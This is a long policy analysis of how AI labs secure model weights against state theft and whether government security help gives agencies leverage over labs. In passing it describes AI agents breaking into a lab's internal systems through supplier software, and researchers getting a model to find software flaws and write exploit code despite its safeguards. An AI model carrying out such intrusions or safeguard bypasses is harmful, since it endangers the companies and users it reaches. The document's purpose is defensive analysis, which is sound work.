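If each layer stops half of the attackers who reach it, four layers let through about 6 per cent and eight let through 0.4 per cent. But if one administrator's password opens all eight, they amount to a single layer. RAND also warns that strength on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another, so Larkfield, the imaginary lab, gains little from perfect software if a visitor can walk out with a disk.

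The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at AI companies and six government security specialists. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack routes. They largely agreed about levels one and two but disagreed completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the level three measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. Nobody has published a test of the levels against a real intelligence service.

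RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level five, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND didn't explain what that help should be, because it limited its report to what labs can do themselves.

### Planning for level five

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make security level five, the top level, something a lab could build. Its participants include lab executives, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft covers the measures that take longest to prepare, so that a lab could reach level five by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

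The draft puts a lab's most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where machines run only code that staff have tested and digitally signed. Engineers can't type new commands there. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. If Larkfield needed to move a whole model to another enclave, its staff would have to carry it there on an encrypted disk.

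The chips need changes too. In the draft's design, weights arrive encrypted and only the AI chip decrypts them, so someone who controls the rest of the server or taps a cable gets scrambled data. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand a physical attack. A lab has to ask for such features years ahead, before the manufacturer finishes the chip's design.

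For the buildings, the draft borrows the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The rules require shielding against radio signals, double doors that admit one person at a time, and at least two authorised people present. One important change is that the lab's own security chief approves the room, so Larkfield could follow the rules without giving an official any power over the building.

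An isolated network can't serve paying customers. The draft covers training, research and internal use, and RAND similarly exempted models in commercial service from full isolation. RAND thought standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. So level five mostly protects models that a lab hasn't released, and the weights behind a public chatbot remain more exposed.

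### Which attackers labs say they can stop

Labs have set their stated targets below level five. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy covered criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level four on RAND's scale for a model that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues see such a model as the main case for level five.

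Outsiders' estimates of labs' current security tend to be even lower. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, puts most labs at level two or three and says that level five could take five years of research. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, one of the task force's leaders said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which even RAND's second level rules out. The speaker expected this to become less common, and it may have by now.

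Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the 2026 draft. They don't necessarily endorse all of it, but people who know the labs' defences from the inside were still treating level five as a goal for 2028 or later.

Protecting the weights also does not protect the methods a lab uses to train them. In their later study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack routes to these methods, and point out that someone can pass on a method in a short conversation. An enclave cannot prevent that. They also suggest that most leading developers might already have many of the lower-level measures in place, but they don't give a count.

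### Warnings about attackers

Threat intelligence is the first form of help in NSPM-11, and it can help defend almost every route. An agency might learn that a foreign service has an engineer's password, that it has broken into the firm behind Larkfield's payroll software, or that someone opened a crate of network equipment on its way to the data centre. Each warning lets Larkfield block one attack, but the route stays open to the next unless Larkfield also changes how its passwords, suppliers or deliveries work.

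Software flaws that nobody has reported to the maker are a harder case. RAND expects state attackers to have many of these at any time. If an agency knows of one, it can tell Larkfield to switch the program off before a fix exists, which no commercial product could do. But an agency that hacks foreign networks needs such flaws for its own work. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An agency may decide to keep a flaw for its own use instead of warning Larkfield, which would never find out.

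To get relevant warnings, Larkfield would have to tell the agency which software, suppliers and cloud services it uses. That list would help a thief, so it needs protection. The agency doesn't need the model's weights or a say in how Larkfield responds.

### Attack tests, and what Cathedral found without the government

A joint red-team exercise can cover more routes at once, because the testers combine them as a real attacker would. They might steal a login, use it to reach a supplier's software, and get from there to a server. RAND's fourth security level calls for testers with experience of intelligence agencies and for repeated attempts to smuggle model weights out.

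Private testers can already do part of this. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and chat messages on Slack. Anthropic said that Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents got in through business software from other companies.

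Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, customers' conversations with Claude or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic then told federal officials and disabled the software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

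The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it did. Both have something at stake, since Cathedral sells security to the government and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the problem was real and common to companies that connect outside software to their own systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

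This was a supplier route, one of the six kinds a lab most needs to close, and nobody needed secret intelligence to find it. Cathedral has several federal customers, but it ran the test under Anthropic's own programme. An agency that offered Larkfield the same sort of test would duplicate one Larkfield can buy.

The test shows much less about the weights. Cathedral's agents didn't reach them, and nobody outside knows whether they could have with another month. A state's hackers could have kept quiet and used what they found. Salaries and job offers show who feels underpaid, and chat messages show who works on which model. A foreign intelligence service could use both to choose an engineer to approach, and could then reach the weights through that person even if its hackers never got near them.

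Government testers would be worth having for attack methods that private firms don't know, such as a technique an agency has recently seen a foreign service use. Larkfield would have to show the testers its defences, and they would leave with a list of weaknesses it hadn't yet fixed. They wouldn't need access to the weights, because they could target a dummy file instead. They also wouldn't need authority over the repairs, although the list would give their agency some leverage over Larkfield until the repairs were finished.

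### Vetting for the insider route

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. To address this, the SL5 draft sets out five tiers of screening, based on how much access a person has. Everyone would fill in a form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the lab would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call it the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance. They leave open whether level five will require official help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. Of the six forms of help, vetting fills the clearest gap, because a private investigator can't search an intelligence agency's files.

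The agency needs names and a description of each person's access, but not the model weights, and Larkfield can keep the final decision. The three kinds of official help differ a good deal in how much they would burden Larkfield. Information sharing could stay voluntary, while a classified contract would bring inspections and conditions.

### Joint research on chips and isolation

NSPM-11 offers joint research only where companies couldn't do the work alone, and hardware is the obvious subject. RAND wanted a device that would hold a model's weights and let staff run the model but never copy it. The SL5 draft calls for chips that keep their contents secret even when an attacker controls the server around them. It leaves open whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from a state.

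An agency could contribute its experience of breaking such equipment. It could also pay for work that no single lab would fund, since a safer chip helps every lab that buys it. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort of this kind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

Larkfield would have to reveal how its servers and chips work together, which may be a trade secret. It wouldn't have to reveal the weights, because researchers can test a protective device on a freely available model or on a file of random numbers of the same size. The bigger difficulty is that the agency might classify the results, in which case most of Larkfield's engineers wouldn't be allowed to read the manual for their own equipment.

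The research would also come too late for the models labs are training today. A chip feature invented in 2027 may not reach a data centre until 2029 or 2030.

### Data centres, guards and shielding

Government experience is more immediately useful for securing buildings. Agencies have spent decades protecting rooms against break-ins, hidden devices and equipment that reads a computer's electrical signals from a distance. Few commercial builders know how to defend well against such equipment. An adviser could look at Larkfield's plans and point out that a cable duct runs under a public car park, or that a cleaning firm has keys to the server hall.

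To get this advice, Larkfield would have to share floor plans, equipment lists and the location of the machines that hold the weights, but it would not have to give access to the model. If an agency went beyond advice and formally approved the rooms, Larkfield could lose some control over the building, because an official who can approve a room can usually also withdraw that approval. The SL5 draft avoids this by leaving approval to the lab.

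Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House ordered a plan for new high-security government computing centres. A lab that put a model in one would benefit from the guards and shielding already there, but it would be handing custody of the model to the government. If Larkfield's aim is to protect the model from theft, it can ask for the building's design and build its own.

Several agencies may offer this kind of help, and the White House told them to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". If four of them ask for the floor plans and Larkfield gives each a copy, four more copies could leak. Larkfield would do better to give a copy to only one agency.

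### Support like that for defence suppliers

The government gives defence suppliers filters, scans and automated tests that mainly address known software flaws and badly protected logins. RAND puts most such defences in the first two or three of its security levels. A leading lab should already have them, and can buy any it lacks.

An agency could provide these services without access to the model weights, as long as accepting the help didn't oblige the lab to hand over disk images, as defence suppliers must.

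### Routes, disclosures and control

The table lists the six forms of help, with judgements about what each could do if an agency provided it well.

| Form of help | Routes it could make harder | What Larkfield reveals | Does the agency need the weights? | Does it need a say in decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Particular attacks through stolen logins, unknown flaws, suppliers, hardware or insiders | Its software and suppliers | No | No |
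| Attack tests | Stolen logins, software flaws, suppliers, physical entry | Weaknesses it hasn't fixed | No, with a dummy file | No |
| Staff vetting | Insiders | Names, histories and access | No | No, but advice can become a veto |
| Joint research | Hardware, and links between sites | How its servers and chips work | No | No, unless the results are secret |
| Data centre security | Physical entry, tampering with hardware | Floor plans and equipment lists | No, unless the model moves to a government site | No, unless an agency approves the rooms |
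| Technical support | Stolen logins, known flaws | Domain lookups and exposed machines | No, unless disk images come with it | No |

None of the six forms requires custody of the weights or authority over them. Where the table has an "unless", the agency would gain control through an extra term in the agreement, which Larkfield could leave out without losing the protection. But every form requires Larkfield to reveal something a thief would want.

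### Whether a lab could buy this protection by itself

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies can't protect their model weights alone against a state determined to steal them. In his view, only the government has the necessary knowledge, can vet staff intensively and can threaten leakers with prison. He called for data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with the NSA constantly trying to break in to test their defences. He also expected the government to become closely involved in building the most advanced AI, and saw security help as a step towards that.

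Gladstone AI, a consultancy, reached a similar view of the danger in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argued that the data centres then in use were open to Chinese espionage and sabotage, that many of their critical parts came from Chinese suppliers, and that strong protection would be hard to add later. If that is right, a briefing about hackers does little to protect a lab whose data centre already contains many parts it can't trust.

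Whether a lab's weights are safe depends on isolation, trustworthy hardware and careful staffing, which the lab gets by spending money and accepting slower work. Suppose foreign services obtain ten of a lab's passwords in a year, and an agency learns of three in time to warn the lab. The lab can cancel those three. If it keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, none of the ten would let someone abroad reach them. A lab can also hire people who have much of the government's knowledge. Rob Joyce, formerly the NSA's head of cybersecurity, helped with the SL5 draft.

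This reply is strong for stolen logins and most software flaws, but weaker for other routes. An isolated network doesn't stop an engineer who works inside it or a chip that someone altered before delivery. The only clue to either may be in a foreign service's own communications, which a lab can't lawfully intercept. As Larkfield spends more on isolation, more of its remaining risk comes from people and suppliers, so a good warning or a vetting check becomes more valuable to it.

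Voluntary help also can't make a lab spend money on security. Engineers dislike working in windowless rooms where they can't type a command, and a lab that imposes these conditions may fall behind one that doesn't. A separate RAND study examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries got companies to follow security rules. It identified four foundations: capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The help in NSPM-11 comes with neither checks nor enforcement. A briefing might frighten executives into spending more, but if it doesn't, the agency can't compel them. Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement is stronger on making labs spend than on technical knowledge, though outside audits or a legal security standard could also do this without an agency holding the weights.

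The disagreement among RAND's experts matters to both sides' arguments. If level three already stops everyone, Larkfield hardly needs the agencies. If nothing stops a state's best operation, neither purchases nor help will protect the weights, and a government that took custody of them would face the same attackers. Voluntary help is most useful between these extremes, where a few more obstacles can make an operation fail or delay it until the model is out of date.

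Some help is worth accepting now because the chips and buildings for level five may not exist before 2028, and even then models in public service will stay connected to the internet. A warning can reach Larkfield this week, and on the same day Larkfield can start reducing the number of people and suppliers who could reach the weights.

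## Whether help has given agencies leverage over companies

An agency that helps Larkfield might gain leverage over it without holding the weights or issuing an order. In most public cases where the government pressed a technology company or took its data, the government's power came from a statute, a contract or its size as a customer, and it would have had that power even if the company had never accepted help. But the evidence is limited, partly because the NSA can keep its dealings with companies secret.

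### The suit over Google's dealings with the NSA

On February 4, 2010, newspapers reported that Google had turned to the NSA after Chinese hackers broke into its systems. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for any cybersecurity agreement between the two and for their communications about Google's failure to encrypt Gmail by default. EPIC (2011) said such an agreement could reveal that the NSA was developing technical standards to make surveillance of internet users easier. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records, and EPIC sued.

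The D.C. Circuit ruled for the NSA in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), relying on a 1959 law that excuses the agency from disclosing its activities. The judges held that a relationship with any private company is such an activity, even if the company made the first approach. The NSA didn't have to search its files before refusing the records request, and press reports about the relationship did not oblige it to confirm anything. The judges added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if a records request could expose them.

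Larkfield might welcome this secrecy after a break-in. But if the NSA asked a company for something improper in return for help, outsiders couldn't find out through a records request. The suit is therefore not evidence for or against the NSA having leverage over Google. The ruling covered only the agency's records and did not forbid Google from describing the arrangement. A lab could insist that its own agreement leave it free to do the same.

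### What the Snowden documents revealed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreign targets' emails and other data from companies including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. A 2008 surveillance law let the government compel the companies to comply. Yahoo had fought earlier orders of this kind in a secret court and lost.

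An NSA slide dates Google's inclusion in PRISM to January 2009, about a year before Google asked the agency for help, so the help can't have given the NSA its power to collect Google users' data through PRISM.

The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres abroad, and between Yahoo's, without the companies' knowledge. The traffic information that Google had reportedly agreed to provide in 2010 could have helped the NSA do this, but no published document shows that it did. The interception worked because Google had not yet encrypted its links, which it then hurried to do.

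The documents came closer to confirming EPIC's fear in one respect. They suggested that the NSA had used its technical advice to steer a federal standard for generating random numbers towards a design it could break. The government's standards agency later dropped that design. If the NSA offers to help design chips that protect model weights, Larkfield should have independent cryptographers check the result. It should also encrypt weights on every link between its buildings, including links it believes only it can reach.

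### The export-control letter of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

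Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

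The Commerce Department based the letter on two export-control powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The firm called this use of them unprecedented. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

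Neither power depends on a company having accepted help, whether or not the letter was lawful. The report that started these events also came from another company. Anthropic's earlier cooperation neither caused nor prevented the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that US officials had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch.

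The department had often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had not explained why they singled out Anthropic. This led some people to suspect a connection with the company's Pentagon dispute, though that remains speculation. A public rule for all developers would have made favouritism easier to rule out.

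Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks before. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

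A letter from Lutnick reportedly recorded further undertakings, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The company also announced that it would:

- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- notify them quickly of serious ways around those safeguards
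- show them its threat intelligence reports before publication
- provide staff and computing power for joint research

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier work, so the government didn't extract all of it in June. Still, a company whose best models are offline has little leverage to negotiate a partnership. In this case an existing legal power led to closer cooperation, whereas people usually fear that government help will lead to government power over companies. The cooperation may then give the government grounds to use that power, because the next report of a serious weakness could come from Anthropic itself.

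### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing these and could not directly see how the department used the model.

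On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

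President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

The courts have split. In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had violated the procurement law it relied on. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to one (2026, *The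 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The department's power came from buying software and from procurement law, and had little to do with security help. But officials had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, so they had seen a good deal of the company from the inside. The department first identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic on March 2, 2026, after the public threats. Passing the vetting didn't protect Anthropic, but there is no sign that the department used what it learned from the vetting against the company.

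### The contract terms in NSPM-11

In June, NSPM-11 extended much of the Pentagon's position to all the national security agencies. It bars suppliers from disabling military AI systems or repeatedly defying its policies, and orders agencies to end the contracts of companies that do, including subcontracts. An agency can end a contract "for convenience" even if the company is not at fault.

The White House allowed exceptions of up to a year, with threat intelligence sharing as one possible ground. An agency head who grants one must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. So if Larkfield receives secret warnings under a military contract and then quarrels with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, the warnings may depend on a temporary exception. A separate security agreement that isn't a contract for services would probably fall outside this provision, though an official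 could still end it for other reasons.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government's strategy in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Under the heading "Manufacturing leverage", he explains that the government can't outbuild the labs and so has to shape its relationship with them. It offers contracts, joint security research and threat intelligence, writes penalties into the contracts, and uses several competing suppliers so that it can do without any one of them. Nguyen broadly approves of this strategy. His account doesn't prove that any official has threatened to withhold a warning, but a lab should take seriously that a former NSA official describes the help as an incentive.

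### Thirty days with an unreleased model

On June 2, ten days before the export-control letter, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to design a framework through which labs could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government and the lab may choose the trusted partners together.

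Trump said that nothing in this part of the order authorised officials to require a licence to release a model. But he did not change agencies' other legal powers, and Lutnick used one of them to require a licence for two models. The order's limit had the same weakness as the ban on demands in the 2015 information-sharing law, because each restricts only what officials may do under the document that contains it.

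On June 26 OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed a wider release at the government's request. The company said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default but thought complying would be the best path to a broad release. What happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier may have influenced this decision, though no public evidence shows that it did. Because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, it had nothing obvious to challenge in court.

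Leading AI companies agreed to the finished framework at the White House on August 4. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it. She wrote that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either phrase.

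The government has a decent reason to keep the exact threshold secret. A foreign service could learn from it which hacking skills worry the United States most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. But a lab that can't tell whether its next model is covered has to ask the NSA, which gives officials a say in the lab's planning before any formal review begins.

Nolan also reported that the models would sit in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs and limits on employee access. If the lab runs those environments, the arrangement could make the weights harder to steal, but if an agency runs them, it would hold the weights for up to a month.

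### How help could still turn into leverage

Larkfield could come to depend on an agency's warnings and let its own security team shrink. The agency could then pressure it by threatening to stop the warnings. No company in these episodes is known to have given in for fear of losing security help. The pressure on Anthropic came from losing customers. Its $200 million agreement was small for a company whose valuation later passed $900 billion, but the ban on contractors threatened far more of its business. The government also depended on Anthropic. Immediately after blacklisting the company, the Defense Department was still pursuing a contract and told it "we are very close here". A lab whose models the agencies badly want can refuse more of their demands than a start-up can.

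An agency's knowledge of a company's weaknesses is a more serious worry. The Amazon report showed how quickly officials may act on a flaw, and a government test team could leave Larkfield with a list of them. The NSA is supposed to offer labs security help while its director decides which models are covered. An engineer who confides a problem to the agency's security staff might give its reviewers a reason to delay a release. The 2015 law's limits on regulatory use may not help, because a report on a model's safeguards, or a test team's findings, may not count as an indicator.

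The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that a company can lose favour by refusing the government, but Anthropic was refusing the department's terms for using its models, not an offer of security help. No agency is publicly known to have punished a lab for declining a briefing or a sensor. Google turned away an FBI agent after the Chinese intrusion, with no public sign that it lost the NSA's help. However, an official could quietly punish a refusal by sending fewer warnings, and the lab could not tell whether it was being punished or there were fewer threats to report.

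Agencies might also influence a lab through former officials who work there. OpenAI, whose board includes a former NSA director, accepted the request to delay GPT-5.6. Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence agencies, but it sued the Pentagon. Two companies are too few to show whether such hires give agencies influence, but they evidently don't guarantee that a lab will comply.

Of the ways help could give agencies leverage, the evidence best supports voluntary practices becoming requirements in effect. Between June and September 2026 the government moved from offering to test models, to requesting that one be delayed, to a framework the leading labs accepted, and then to an accord with deadlines for auditors. No statute required any of this, but a leading lab that dropped out now would have to explain why. The help in NSPM-11 has not become a requirement in this way so far. It could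 if, for instance, the minimum standards due in January made federal vetting of staff an expected part of good security.

Some labs want firmer rules. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by law, and that the same rules should apply to every frontier developer. A statute protects a lab much better than an expectation that officials convey in meetings, because the lab can read the statute, compare its treatment with a competitor's and go to court.

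### Why refusing help may not keep a lab independent

If the powers don't come from the help, Larkfield can't escape them by refusing it. Commerce could have written to Anthropic in June even if the company had never spoken to an agency, and in 2021 the FBI needed only a warrant to enter private Exchange servers. Refusing help may also make the lab's weights easier to steal. In June the government barred foreigners from two models within days of learning of a partial bypass of one model's safeguards. A theft of the weights would be far worse, because the thief could try to remove the safeguards entirely, and it would give officials a much stronger case for inspections, licences or government custody.

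Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year, that good help would reduce this to 7 per cent, and that half of all thefts would lead the government to take control of the lab's models. The chance of a theft that leads to a takeover is then 5 per cent without help and 3.5 per cent with it. Accepting help makes Larkfield more likely to keep control of its models, as long as the help adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the chance of losing control in some other way.

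The same calculation can justify refusing help. If a routine indicator feed lowers the chance of theft by only 0.2 percentage points, it is worth at most 0.1 points of extra risk. A lab might reasonably accept a private warning that requires it to reveal almost nothing about itself, but decline a sensor that adds little to its own monitoring.

The argument also assumes that officials would act with or without inside information. They may already have the power to intervene, but they still need a reason, and a company that shows them more of its faults gives them more reasons. Larkfield can limit this by deciding who receives what information, though it can't do much about reports from customers, competitors or former staff.

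### Terms that would limit leverage

No partnership agreement under NSPM-11 is public. Existing programmes and the June 2 order contain some useful terms, though each has a gap.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | The testing framework, for which the June 2 order calls for terms on confidentiality, use and intellectual property | The government hasn't published the terms |
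| A time limit | The same framework, which allows access for up to 30 days | What happens to any copies afterwards |
| A right to leave | The Defense Department's voluntary programme for its suppliers | The duties in the supplier's contracts continue |
| A civilian contact | The 2015 law, under which companies send indicators to Homeland Security | The department forwards them to the Defense Department |
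| Approval of outsiders | CISA's incident response, in which the company must approve any private specialists | Other agencies' access to the findings |

Larkfield should ask for more than these. It could keep security help in a separate agreement from anything it sells to the government, so that a dispute over a product doesn't automatically end the warnings. It should be able to drop one service and keep the others. The agency could also promise not to pass test results to officials who decide on purchases, export licences or model releases, except when there is an immediate danger to life. A civilian contact would help most if that person could stop other offices from making separate demands, which a mailbox at CISA could not do.

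Informal requests need a separate rule. If an official asks Larkfield to postpone a release, the lab can ask the official to put the request in writing and either cite the legal authority for it or state that there is none. Officials with a good reason should be able to do this easily, unless the details are secret, in which case a lawyer with a security clearance could read them.

No agreement of this kind would have stopped the June letter, because an agency can't normally sign away powers that Congress gave it. Larkfield can still make such an order less damaging by verifying the nationality of its business users in advance. Anthropic lost all its Fable customers for more than two weeks because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A lab that had already checked could have kept serving some of its business users while it negotiated. Checking passports would annoy customers and create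 another store of personal data to protect, so Larkfield might do it only for its most capable models.
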